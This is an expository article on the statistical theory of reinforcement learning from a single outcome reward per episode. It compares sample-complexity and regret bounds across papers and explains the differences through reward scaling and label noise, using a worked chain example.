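# Statistical theory of reinforcement learning from outcome rewards

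## The problem: many decisions, one score

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies sequences of decisions. A learner repeatedly takes actions that change its situation, and numbers called rewards measure how well it is doing. In the textbook setting, the learner gets a reward after every action. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, it takes many steps and gets one score at the end. For example, a checker accepts or rejects a finished proof, a patient has or has not recovered after a course of treatment, or a person rates a language model's whole answer rather than its individual words.

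The statistical theory is mostly about how many complete runs a learner needs to find a good way of acting, and how many more that is than it would need with a reward at every step. Most of the theorems date from 2020 or later, and they seem to disagree widely. In some, learning from a single score increases the data needed by a modest factor, while in others the increase is exponential. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the set-up, so the definitions need some care.

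The worry is much older. Minsky (1961), in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, used the name "credit-assignment problem" for the question of which of a program's vast number of internal decisions deserve credit when it wins a game of chess. Sutton's (1984) doctoral dissertation was titled *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes the problem as associating actions with their long-term consequences. Minsky also quoted Allen Newell, an early builder of chess programs, who found it "extremely doubtful" that a bare win, loss or draw holds enough information for any learning in the time available. One way to test this claim about the amount of information is to count how many episodes learning takes.

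### The decision process

The standard model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a horizon $H$ (the number of steps), a starting state $s_1$, a transition rule $P_h(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of the next state, and a step reward $r_h^\star(s,a)$ that gives the amount added to the total by taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, the next state does not depend on anything earlier. When a language model writes a proof, the state can be the text so far and the action the next piece of text. Transitions are then deterministic, because adding the same piece to the same text always gives the same result.

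A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability $\pi_h(a \mid s)$ of each action in each state. One run of the task is an episode, and it leaves behind a trajectory $\tau = (s_1,a_1,\dots,s_H,a_H)$. A policy's value is the total reward it earns on average:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h^\star(s_h,a_h)\Big].$$

Let $\pi^\star$ be the best policy. The learner must output a policy $\hat\pi$ with $J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \le \varepsilon$, usually with high probability because the data are random. The sample complexity is the number of episodes $n$ this takes.

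Two further functions break the total into pieces. The Q-function is the reward that policy $\pi$ can expect from step $h$ onwards if it starts in state $s$ with action $a$, and the value function is the average of the Q-function over the policy's own choice of action:

$$Q_h^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{h'=h}^{H} r_{h'}^\star(s_{h'},a_{h'}) \,\Big|\, s_h=s,\, a_h=a\Big], \qquad V_h^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_h(\cdot\mid s)}\big[Q_h^\pi(s,a)\big].$$

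The Bellman equation ties each step to the next one. For the best policy it reads

$$Q_h^\star(s,a) = r_h^\star(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P_h(\cdot\mid s,a)}\Big[\max_{a'} Q_{h+1}^\star(s',a')\Big], \qquad Q_{H+1}^\star = 0.$$

One can use this equation to compute $Q^\star$ backwards from the last step, choosing in every state the action with the largest $Q^\star$. The right-hand side is called the one-step backup, or the Bellman operator applied to $Q_{h+1}^\star$. For a fixed policy $\pi$, the same equation holds with the average over $\pi$'s actions in place of the maximum.

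Learning algorithms rely heavily on this step-to-step structure. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) contrasted older methods, which learn from the difference between a prediction and the final outcome, with new ones that learn from the difference between successive predictions. But the first term on the right of the Bellman equation is the step reward, which an ordinary algorithm reads from the data and an outcome-based learner does not observe.

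### What the data contain

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, write the two data formats side by side. With step rewards, which they call process supervision, one episode yields

$$(s_1,a_1,r_1,\; s_2,a_2,r_2,\; \dots,\; s_H,a_H,r_H).$$

With an outcome label it yields

$$(s_1,a_1,\; s_2,a_2,\; \dots,\; s_H,a_H,\; Y).$$

The learner still observes every state and action, and lacks only information about which of them were good.

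To connect the label to the goal, theorists usually assume

$$\mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid \tau\,] = \sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h^\star(s_h,a_h).$$

The assumption is that if the same trajectory were labelled many times, the labels would average to its true total reward. Jia and colleagues assume that the label equals the total. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, allow it to be noisy as long as the average is right, which makes a large difference to the amount of data needed. The assumption excludes a scorer with a consistent bias, such as one towards long answers, because averaging does not remove bias. It also requires the aggregation rule, the function that turns step rewards into the outcome, to be a sum. A task that fails whenever a single step fails follows a different rule and can be far harder.

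People who train language models often use "process supervision" to mean labeling whether the reasoning so far is correct. Such a label differs from the step reward $r_h^\star$, because a correct line of a proof can add nothing to the total. Theorems about step rewards therefore do not automatically apply to correctness labels.

Data also differ in who chose the actions. In the offline setting the learner receives $n$ trajectories that some fixed behaviour policy $\mu$ produced, and it cannot ask for any others, so everything hangs on whether those records include the states and actions that a good policy would use (the question of coverage). Jia and colleagues work mainly in this setting, and Ren and Xie entirely so. In the online setting, which Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study, the learner picks a policy, runs it for an episode, looks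 at the result and picks again. It can go and look at whatever it is unsure about, but it has to work out where to look. For online learners there is a second way of keeping score besides sample complexity, namely regret, the total reward lost while learning:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(n) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \big(J(\pi^\star) - J(\pi_t)\big),$$

where $\pi_t$ is the policy of episode $t$. A learner that experiments recklessly for a while and then outputs an excellent policy does well on sample complexity and badly on regret.

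### When is one score enough?

The weakest sense of "enough" is learnability, which means that for every $\varepsilon > 0$, some finite number of episodes suffices. A problem isn't learnable in this sense when two environments produce exactly the same data but require different policies, because more data of the same kind can't distinguish them.

A stricter standard requires the number of episodes to grow no faster than a polynomial in $H$, $1/\varepsilon$ and whatever measures the size of the problem. A learner that needs $2^H$ episodes meets the weak standard but not this one. At $H = 50$, it would need about $10^{15}$ episodes.

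The most demanding standard is that learning from outcome labels has the same sample complexity as learning from step rewards, up to logarithmic factors such as powers of $\log H$ or $\log n$.

Authors do not always say which standard they mean, and a reader who mixes them up will see contradictions that are not there. Jia and colleagues conclude that learning from outcomes is no more difficult statistically than learning from step rewards, "up to polynomial factors in horizon", which is the polynomial standard. Ren and Xie find that learning from one label per trajectory requires an extra factor of $H$ in episodes compared with step rewards, so the logarithmic standard fails in their setting. These results are compatible because a factor of $H$ is polynomial in the horizon. The extra factor can still matter in practice, since it means a thousand times as much data for a task of 1,000 steps.

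None of these standards accounts for computing time. A sample-complexity theorem counts episodes and ignores the computation done on them, which can be substantial. In every round, the main algorithm of Chen and colleagues searches jointly over all candidate Q-functions and reward functions for the pair that best combines an optimistic forecast with a good fit to the data, and measuring the fit requires a further minimisation inside the search. They acknowledge that optimisation problems of this type are computationally inefficient, and they offer a simpler algorithm for deterministic transitions. The positive theorems therefore mostly establish that the data contain enough information, without establishing that a computer can extract it in reasonable time.

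### Function classes and what they must contain

If there are few states, a learner can keep a table with one entry per state and action. Theorists call this the tabular case. If the state is a page of text, no table is big enough, and the learner has to generalise. The usual device is a function class, a set of candidates fixed in advance from which the learner chooses. Outcome-based learners typically need two of them: a class $\mathcal{F}$ of candidate Q-functions and a class $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate step-reward functions. The number of episodes then depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates and not on the number of states. (For infinite classes, a covering number, which counts how many candidates one needs to come close to all the others, plays the same role.)

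Realizability is the assumption that the candidate class $\mathcal{R}$ contains the true reward function $r^\star$ and the candidate class $\mathcal{F}$ contains $Q^\star$, the best policy's Q-function. This assumption is hard to drop entirely, though many theorems tolerate a small approximation error.

Bellman completeness is stronger and less natural. It requires that the one-step backup of every candidate also lies in the learner's class. With $\mathcal{T}_r$ for the Bellman operator that uses reward function $r$,

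$$\mathcal{T}_r f \in \mathcal{F} \quad \text{for every } f \in \mathcal{F} \text{ and every } r \in \mathcal{R}.$$

The reason lies in how a learner tests a candidate. It would like to know whether $f_h(s,a)$ matches its backup, but it sees only one random next state $s'$, so it compares $f_h(s,a)$ with the noisy target $y = r_h(s,a) + \max_{a'} f_{h+1}(s',a')$. The average squared gap is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f_h(s,a) - y)^2 \mid s,a\big] = \big(f_h(s,a) - (\mathcal{T}_r f)_h(s,a)\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(y \mid s,a).$$

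The first term measures error, and the second is variance from the random transitions. Because the variance changes with $f$, a learner that minimised the whole expression might prefer a wrong candidate with a small variance. The remedy is to find the function $g$ in the class that best predicts $y$ and subtract its squared gap. If the class contains the backup, the best $g$ is the backup and its squared gap is exactly the variance, so the subtraction leaves only the error. If the class doesn't contain the backup, even the best $g$ has a squared gap larger than the variance, so the subtraction also removes part of the real error and a wrong candidate can look right. Chen and colleagues use a second, larger class for $g$, which somewhat relaxes the requirement that the class contain the backup.

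Enlarging the class can break completeness. Adding candidates can only help realizability, but each new candidate brings new backups that must also be in the class. Outcome labels also make completeness more demanding. A learner that observes step rewards needs backups only under the true reward, whereas Ren and Xie, and Chen and colleagues, both require completeness for every reward function in $\mathcal{R}$, because their learners have to evaluate backups under guessed rewards. With deterministic transitions, the variance term is zero, so Chen and colleagues have nothing to subtract and do not need completeness.

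### Two ways to scale the reward

Some papers, including Ren and Xie's, put each step reward in $[0,1]$, so the total can reach $H$. Others, including those by Jia and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, put the total in $[0,1]$. This choice changes the exponent of $H$ in every rate, because an error of $\varepsilon$ is a much stricter requirement when the total can reach $H$ than when it can only reach 1.

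For example, Chen and colleagues need on the order of $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes and Ren and Xie need $H^4/\varepsilon^2$, if one leaves out coverage and the size of the function classes. The first looks cheaper. To compare them, take a problem with step rewards in $[0,1]$ and divide all rewards by $H$. The total now lies in $[0,1]$, the bound of Chen and colleagues applies, and the permitted error has shrunk from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon/H$. Their count becomes

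$$\frac{H^3}{(\varepsilon/H)^2} = \frac{H^5}{\varepsilon^2},$$

which is larger than $H^4/\varepsilon^2$. (One result is online and the other offline, so this is no verdict on the algorithms.)

Converting in the other direction can fail. A problem whose total reward is at most 1 might give all of it at a single step. Multiplying its rewards by $H$ makes that step's reward $H$, which is outside the range that a theorem for step rewards in $[0,1]$ permits. The rescaling works only if every step's reward is at most $1/H$, a condition known as reward uniformity. Jiang and Agarwal (2018), in *Open Problem*, suspected that technical assumptions in the existing upper bounds had hidden the real difficulty of long horizons, and asked whether one could prove a lower bound that grows with the horizon without those assumptions. *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning*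 (2021) reports that several of the best tabular bounds gain extra factors of $H$ when only the total reward is bounded and uniformity is not assumed. An algorithm from 2020 nevertheless reduced the dependence on $H$ to $\log^3 H$, though its bound is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions.

These results are for learners with step rewards, so they set the baseline for judging outcome labels. However, if every step has its own states, there are at least $H$ states, so a bound that is logarithmic in $H$ but polynomial in the number of states still grows polynomially with the length of the task.

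### A chain of H steps

A very small environment is enough to show most of what goes wrong and right with outcome labels. Ren and Xie use it to prove their lower bound. There is one state per step, $s_1,\dots,s_H$, and the learner moves from each to the next whatever it does. At every step it has two actions, 0 and 1, and one of them is better. A hidden string $\theta = (\theta_1,\dots,\theta_H)$ of zeros and ones records which. The better action pays $(1+\Delta)/2$ and the worse one $(1-\Delta)/2$, where $\Delta$ is a gap between 0 and 1. Step rewards are thus in $[0,1]$, and a trajectory with $m$ wrong actions has the total

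$$\frac{H(1+\Delta)}{2} - m\Delta.$$

The chain has no transitions to learn and no hard-to-reach states. The learner only has to find $\theta$, one of $2^H$ possible strings. If it knows $\Delta$, realizability holds by construction and its class $\mathcal{R}$ has $2^H$ members, so $\log |\mathcal{R}|$ is only $H \log 2$.

In an example with $H = 3$, $\Delta = 0.2$ and $\theta = (1,0,1)$, a right action has reward 0.6 and a wrong one 0.4. Feedback can be the reward at each of the three steps, the exact total, or a noisy label $Y$. Ren and Xie use the most extreme noisy label that the assumption on $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \tau]$ allows, which is $H$ with probability equal to the total divided by $H$, and 0 otherwise.

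| Actions | Step rewards | Exact total | Noisy label (0 or 3): chance of a 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.60 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.53 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.6, 0.4, 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.53 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.53 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.40 |

If step rewards are noiseless and the learner knows $\Delta$, it needs only one episode, whichever actions it takes, because every reward of 0.4 marks a mistake. An exact total gives only the number of mistakes. The three middle rows each have one mistake, in a different place, but their totals are the same, so no single label can locate the mistake.

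Comparing episodes can show which actions were mistakes. Suppose an online learner tries 0, 0, 0 and gets a total of 1.4, which means it made two mistakes. It then tries 1, 0, 0 and the total rises to 1.6, so action 1 is better at step 1. When it tries 0, 1, 0, the total falls to 1.2, so action 0 is better at step 2. The first episode therefore had one mistake at step 1 and none at step 2, so the other must have been at step 3. The learner needed three episodes to find what one episode would have shown with a separate reward for each step.

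An offline learner can't arrange such comparisons and depends on the variety in its records. If the data collector always repeated the step 1 action at step 2, the only recorded sequences would be 000, 001, 110 and 111. Both actions appear at every step, but the first two steps always contain one right action and one wrong one, whether $\theta = (1,0,1)$ or $\theta = (0,1,1)$. The two environments give identical totals on every recorded sequence, so a learner with outcome labels can never tell them apart, although one episode with step rewards would be enough to do so. With these records, the problem fails to meet even the weakest standard, which is being learnable at all. The offline theorems exclude this example by assuming that the behaviour policy depends only on the current state. On the chain, the current state contains no information about earlier actions, so the choices at different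 steps are independent and every combination that the policy allows eventually appears.

Most of the difficulty comes from the noise in the label. Correcting one action still raises the average label by $\Delta = 0.2$, just as it raises the total. But any one label is now either 0 or 3, so the learner has to detect that 3 comes up 53% of the time rather than 47%. On a longer chain with the same $\Delta$, the two percentages are closer together because they differ by $\Delta/H$.

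## Recovering step rewards from a total, and what it costs

One noisy total contains very little information about any single action, so a learner has to combine many totals. Linear regression does this well because the total is a linear function of how many times each state-action pair occurred in the episode, and the learner observes all of these counts.

### Regression on visit counts

Suppose first that the reward depends on the state and the action but not on the step. Let $d(s,a)$ be the number of times an episode takes action $a$ in state $s$. The episode's total reward is then

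$$\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\, r^\star(s,a) = \langle d, r^\star \rangle.$$

Every episode gives one linear equation. The learner knows the coefficients, which are the visit counts, and the step rewards are the unknowns. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, solve these equations by least squares. If episode $i$ has counts $d_i$ and label $Y_i$, their estimate after $n$ episodes is

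$$\hat r = \arg\min_r \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(Y_i - \langle d_i, r\rangle\big)^2 + \lambda \|r\|^2 = \Lambda_n^{-1} \sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i\, d_i, \qquad \Lambda_n = \lambda I + \sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i d_i^\top.$$

The small penalty $\lambda$ selects one answer when the equations allow several.

In the three-step chain from the previous section, each state belongs to one step, so there are six unknown rewards $r_h(a)$, one for each action $a$ at each step $h$. Suppose the learner sees the exact totals for four episodes.

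| Actions | Equation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | $r_1(0)+r_2(0)+r_3(0)$ | 1.4 |
| 1, 0, 0 | $r_1(1)+r_2(0)+r_3(0)$ | 1.6 |
| 0, 1, 0 | $r_1(0)+r_2(1)+r_3(0)$ | 1.2 |
| 0, 0, 1 | $r_1(0)+r_2(0)+r_3(1)$ | 1.6 |

Subtracting the first equation from each of the others gives $r_1(1)-r_1(0)=0.2$, $r_2(1)-r_2(0)=-0.2$ and $r_3(1)-r_3(0)=0.2$. The best sequence is therefore 1, 0, 1, and its total must be $1.4+0.2+0.2=1.8$, although the learner has never tried it. (Three episodes were enough earlier because that learner knew $\Delta$ in advance. Regression makes no use of such knowledge.)

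Four equations can't determine six unknowns, and on this chain more episodes would not help. Adding 0.1 to both rewards at step 1 and subtracting 0.1 from both rewards at step 2 leaves every trajectory's total unchanged, so the learner can't recover the individual step rewards. But it doesn't need them, because a policy's value is an average of totals, so two reward functions that give every possible trajectory the same total also give every policy the same value.

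The ambiguity does harm only when two reward functions agree on the recorded trajectories and disagree on others. This happened with the data collector who always repeated the step 1 action at step 2. From those records we can recover only the sum of the differences at steps 1 and 2, which is $0.2-0.2=0$, but the value of a policy that acts differently at the two steps depends on each difference separately.

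The matrix $\Lambda_n$ measures how much variety the data have. For any count vector $d$, let $\|d\|_{\Lambda_n^{-1}} = \sqrt{d^\top \Lambda_n^{-1} d}$, which is small when many recorded episodes, or combinations of them, resemble $d$. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, the analysis of Efroni and colleagues implies that with high probability, for every $d$ at once,

$$\big|\langle d, \hat r - r^\star\rangle\big| \le \beta_n \|d\|_{\Lambda_n^{-1}}, \qquad \beta_n \approx \sqrt{SAH},$$

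up to logarithmic factors. The $H$ inside $\beta_n$ comes partly from the noise in the label. In their model the step rewards are independent random numbers in $[0,1]$, so errors at different steps partly cancel, and the total typically strays from its mean by at most about $\sqrt{H}/2$, even though it could in principle be anywhere between 0 and $H$. Much depends on this assumption, as will become clear below.

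### From reward estimates to a policy

An online learner also has to decide which policy to run next. Let $d_\pi$ be the expected visit counts of policy $\pi$, so that $J(\pi)=\langle d_\pi, r^\star\rangle$. A learner that knows the transition rule can compute $d_\pi$ for any policy, so its problem is a linear bandit, in which it repeatedly chooses a vector and receives a noisy payoff whose mean is linear in that vector.

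Efroni and colleagues adapt a standard method for linear bandits. Before each episode, the learner fits $\hat r$ and then runs the policy that maximises

$$\langle d_\pi, \hat r\rangle + \beta_n \|d_\pi\|_{\Lambda_n^{-1}}.$$

The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. With high probability, it makes the forecast for each policy at least as high as the policy's true value. If the chosen policy turns out worse than its forecast, the forecast was uncertain, and the episode adds data exactly where they were missing. The quantities $\|d_\pi\|_{\Lambda_n^{-1}}$ of the chosen policies therefore can't stay large for long, and over $n$ episodes they add up to about $\sqrt{SAHn}$. Multiplying by $\beta_n$ gives the regret:

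$$\sqrt{SAH}\cdot\sqrt{SAHn} = SAH\sqrt{n}.$$

A regret of $C\sqrt n$ over $n$ episodes means an average loss of $C/\sqrt n$ per episode. If the learner outputs one of its past policies at random, its expected loss is at most $\varepsilon$ after $C^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, which here is $S^2A^2H^2/\varepsilon^2$. This is polynomial in $S$, $A$ and $H$, so in the tabular case, observing only the total reward of each episode is enough to learn in polynomially many episodes.

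The learner chooses expected counts $d_\pi$, but when transitions are random, the actual counts in an episode differ somewhat from these. Efroni and colleagues regress on the actual counts. This keeps the randomness of the path out of the noise. It also means the reward estimate does not depend on the transition rule, so the same regression works when the learner must also learn the transitions.

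With the bonus, finding the policy with the best forecast means maximising a convex function, which is NP-hard in general. Efroni and colleagues therefore replace the bonus with Thompson sampling, which adds random noise to the estimates and acts as if the noisy estimates were correct. They draw Gaussian noise that is larger where $\Lambda_n$ shows less data, add it to $\hat r$, and solve an ordinary planning problem by working backwards from the last step. This increases regret by a factor of $\sqrt{SA}$. When the transitions are unknown, they also add about $H/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$ to the estimated reward of a state and action visited $N(s,a)$ times. The regret is then about $S^2A^{3/2}H^{3/2}\sqrt n$, provided $SA \ge H$.

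### How low the regret can go

*Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reduces the regret to about $\sqrt{SAH^3n}$ for large $n$. It uses a tighter confidence region for the rewards and a reference model of the transitions that guides exploration.

For comparison, Efroni and colleagues cite $H\sqrt{SAn}$ as the best possible rate with step rewards when rewards and transitions are the same at every step. If these can change between steps, each state counts as $H$ different states and the rate becomes $\sqrt{SAH^3n}$, which is also the rate of Zhang and colleagues. So if their $S$ counts the states of a single step, as the match suggests, a learner that sees only totals eventually does as well as one that sees every reward, up to logarithms. That would meet the strictest of the three standards. The guarantee is asymptotic,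 though, so learning from totals may still do worse at smaller $n$.

Observing only the total is a greater disadvantage if the rewards are not random draws from a fixed distribution. In *Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback*, Lancewicki and Mansour (2025) let an adversary choose new step losses in $[0,1]$ for every episode and compare the learner with the best single policy in hindsight. In this setting, there is no fixed $r^\star$ for regression on visit counts to estimate.

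Their method estimates a different quantity. The usual Q-function measures the loss from step $h$ onwards, which a learner can't calculate from a total. Lancewicki and Mansour define a U-function, the expected loss of the whole trajectory given that it passes through state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$:

$$U_h^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{h'=1}^{H} \ell_{h'}(s_{h'},a_{h'}) \,\Big|\, s_h=s,\ a_h=a\Big].$$

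The difference between $U_h^\pi(s,a)$ and $Q_h^\pi(s,a)$ is the loss before step $h$. Given the current state, that loss does not depend on the next action, so both functions rank the actions in a state identically. To estimate $U$, the learner takes the total loss of an episode that went through $(s,a)$ at step $h$ and divides it by the probability of going there. If the episode went elsewhere, the estimate is zero. This estimate is unbiased. In practice, the learner adds a small constant to the probability, which introduces a slight bias but keeps the estimate from becoming very large at rarely visited states. The learner then shifts probability towards actions with low estimated loss and applies a correction that encourages visits to rarely seen states.

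The table below gives rates for step rewards or losses that lie in $[0,1]$ and may change with the step. It omits logarithms and terms that matter only for small $n$, and its first row uses the reading of Zhang and colleagues' $S$ given above.

| Setting | Regret from totals | Regret from step feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Random rewards, unknown transitions | $\sqrt{SAH^3n}$ (Zhang and colleagues) | $\sqrt{SAH^3n}$ |
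| Adversarial losses, known transitions | $H^2\sqrt{SAn}$ (Lancewicki and Mansour) | $H\sqrt{SAn}$ |
| Adversarial losses, unknown transitions | $H^3S\sqrt{An}$ (Lancewicki and Mansour) | $H^2S\sqrt{An}$ |

Both rates in the second row are optimal, though for totals this requires $SA \ge H^2$. Learning from totals therefore multiplies regret by $H$, or the number of episodes needed by $H^2$. The third row gives the best rates known to Lancewicki and Mansour, but the optimal rate is unknown with either kind of feedback. Their bound greatly improves on an earlier one of $H^5S^6A^{5/2}\sqrt n$.

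All these rates are for the tabular case and grow with the number of states. One way to avoid this growth is to assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in $d$ known features of the state and action. Lancewicki and Mansour credit Cassel and colleagues (2024) with the first algorithm that learns from totals in such linear models when losses are random. Its regret is $\sqrt{d^5H^7n}$, which does not depend on the number of states, but the high powers of $d$ and $H$ leave a lot of room for improvement.

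### A lower bound of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$

Ren and Xie seem to contradict the first row of the table. They prove that a learner can need on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes on the chain when step rewards are in $[0,1]$. The chain has one state per step and two actions, so a regret of $\sqrt{SAH^3n}$ would correspond to only $2H^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes.

Their data collector picks both actions with equal probability at every step, so the records cover everything well. The label is the noisy one from the previous section, which is always either 0 or $H$. The proof is an argument about information. Ren and Xie take a set of at least $e^{H/8}$ hidden strings $\theta$, any two of which differ in at least $H/8$ places. To find the right string, a learner needs about $H/8$ units of information. One label contributes very little, because changing one entry of $\theta$ changes the probability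 of a label of $H$ by only $\Delta/H$. Adding up over the entries and episodes, Ren and Xie show that $n$ labels supply at most

$$\frac{8n\Delta^2}{H}$$

units. They then choose $\Delta = H/(16\sqrt n)$, which makes this $H/32$. That is too little, so for some $\theta$ the learner gets a constant fraction of the steps wrong and loses on the order of $\Delta$ at each. The result is an expected loss of at least

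$$\frac{H^2}{1024\sqrt n}$$

for large $H$ and $n \ge 64H^2$. Their algorithm OPAC matches this rate up to logarithms and a factor for coverage.

The constants in this theorem are very loose. At the smallest permitted $n$, it guarantees a loss of only $H/8192$, about 0.01% of the largest possible total. The theorem shows how the number of episodes grows with $H$, but it isn't suited to estimating how much data a particular task needs.

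On this chain, an online learner would also need on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. If two environments differ only in $\theta_h$, their probabilities of a label of $H$ differ by exactly $\Delta/H$ whatever the learner does, so no choice of actions makes the label more informative about that step. The conflict therefore can't be explained by the fact that Ren and Xie study offline learning while Zhang and colleagues study online learning.

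### How noisy is the label?

The conflict disappears once we account for how much noise each paper allows. The following calculation uses only the chain and elementary statistics, and does not come from any of these papers.

Suppose again that the data collector picks each of the two actions with probability 1/2 at every step, and let the label be the true total plus noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Regression estimates the difference in reward between the two actions at step $h$ by, in effect, comparing the average label of the roughly $n/2$ episodes that took action 1 there with the average label of the rest, after correcting for the other steps. If $n$ is much larger than $H$, this estimate has a standard deviation of about $2\sigma/\sqrt n$.

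The learner picks the wrong action at step $h$ if this error outweighs the true gap $\Delta$. With a large gap this rarely happens, and with a tiny gap it hardly matters. The worst case lies in between, at $\Delta \approx 1.5\sigma/\sqrt n$, where the learner gets about 23% of the steps wrong and loses $\Delta$ at each of them. Its total loss is then

$$H \times \frac{1.5\,\sigma}{\sqrt n} \times 0.23 \approx 0.34\,\frac{H\sigma}{\sqrt n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \approx 0.12\,\frac{H^2\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

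The number of episodes depends on the square of the noise. The same formula holds for step rewards, with $\sigma$ as the noise of a single step's reward, because the learner can then study each step separately.

| What the learner sees | $\sigma$ | Order of $n$ | $n$ for $H=100$, $\varepsilon=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate reward of 0 or 1 at every step | about $1/2$ | $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ | 12 |
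| The sum of $H$ independent rewards of 0 or 1 | about $\sqrt H/2$ | $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ | 1,200 |
| A single label of 0 or $H$ | about $H/2$ | $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ | 120,000 |

In all three rows, the learner estimates the same quantity for the same chain, and the feedback has the same average. When the total is exact, $\sigma = 0$, and a little more than $H$ varied episodes are enough for any $\varepsilon$.

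Efroni and colleagues assume independent step rewards, so their labels belong in the middle row. Zhang and colleagues let the learner observe the accumulated reward. This label also belongs in the middle row if the steps vary independently, and on the chain their rate gives that row's $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. Ren and Xie allow any label between 0 and $H$ with the right average, and their lower bound uses the one with the largest variance, which takes only the values 0 and $H$. These results don't conflict because they are about different labels.

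Ren and Xie attribute the extra factor of $H$ to compressing $H$ reward signals into a single label. The table suggests that this is only part of the explanation. Adding up independent step rewards already compresses them, and on the chain this raises the sample complexity from $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ to $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. The further increase to $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ comes from noise that the label has in addition to the noise in the rewards.

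Their comparison also involves two different kinds of environment. They compare their $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ with a lower bound of $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ for step rewards from earlier work by Xie and colleagues. That lower bound must come from environments other than the chain, where step rewards need only $H^2/\varepsilon^2$. Those environments are presumably difficult because their transitions are hard to learn. Comparing the worst case for one kind of feedback with the worst case for the other is legitimate, and it gives a factor of $H$. On the chain itself, however, the gap between step rewards and a label of 0 or $H$ is a factor of $H^2$.

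The same pattern holds in the adversarial setting. An adversary can raise or lower all $H$ losses of an episode together. These changes do not cancel when added, so the total can vary by an amount of order $H$ even though it is an exact sum. Setting $\sigma \approx H$ in the formula gives a loss of order $H^2/\sqrt n$, or a regret of order $H^2\sqrt n$. For one state and two actions, this matches the order of Lancewicki and Mansour's lower bound of $H^2\sqrt{SAn}$. They start from a known result about playing $H$ bandit problems at once and seeing only the sum of the losses, which is the same problem as the chain. They then place a copy of this problem in each of $S$ states and send the learner to a random state at the start of every episode. Each copy gets about $n/S$ episodes, and the regrets add up to $H^2\sqrt{SAn}$.

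For data collection, the source of the noise therefore matters more than whether the feedback is a single number. A score that adds up many separately judged parts has relatively little noise. A grader whose mood shifts the marks for every part together produces noise of order $H$, as does a single pass-or-fail label whose probability of passing is proportional to the total. Having $H$ independent graders judge each trajectory and averaging their 0-or-$H$ labels would reduce $\sigma$ from $H/2$ to $\sqrt H/2$. This would lower the number of trajectories needed to order $H^3/\varepsilon^2$, but the number of gradings would still be of order $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ because each trajectory requires $H$ of them. The extra grading is worthwhile if trajectories are hard to collect but easy to grade.

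### Scoring an episode in pieces

Between one total and $H$ step rewards there are intermediate options. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, cut each episode into $m$ equal segments and let the learner see the sum of the rewards in each. With $m=1$ this is a total, and with $m=H$ it is ordinary step feedback. One would expect more segments to help a lot. Du and colleagues find, to their own surprise, that the best possible regret does not depend on $m$. (The result is for sums. If the learner gets only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each segment, more segments help enormously.)

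The noise in their model is independent across steps, so the noise in a total grows only as the square root of the number of steps. Rewards also do not depend on the step, so the learner can estimate an action's reward by repeating it. Suppose there is a single state, 100 steps, and noise of standard deviation 1 at each step. A learner that takes the same action 100 times gets a total with noise of standard deviation 10. Dividing by 100 gives an estimate of that action's reward with an error of about 0.1, the same as if the learner had seen all 100 rewards separately and averaged them. Splitting the episode into segments would not improve the estimate, because the learner would add the segment totals together anyway.

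Du and colleagues' algorithm for known transitions uses experimental design to choose policies whose data are informative even about the combination of rewards that is hardest to estimate. When each episode gives a single total, this improves on the regret of Efroni and colleagues by a factor of $\sqrt H$.

On the chain such repetition is impossible, since an episode visits each state only once, and there segments do help. A segment of $H/m$ steps has noise of only about $\sqrt{H/m}/2$, so the formula from above gives

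$$n \approx 0.03\,\frac{H^3}{m\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $H=100$ and $\varepsilon=5$, one total per episode requires 1,200 episodes, ten segments require 120, and a hundred require 12.

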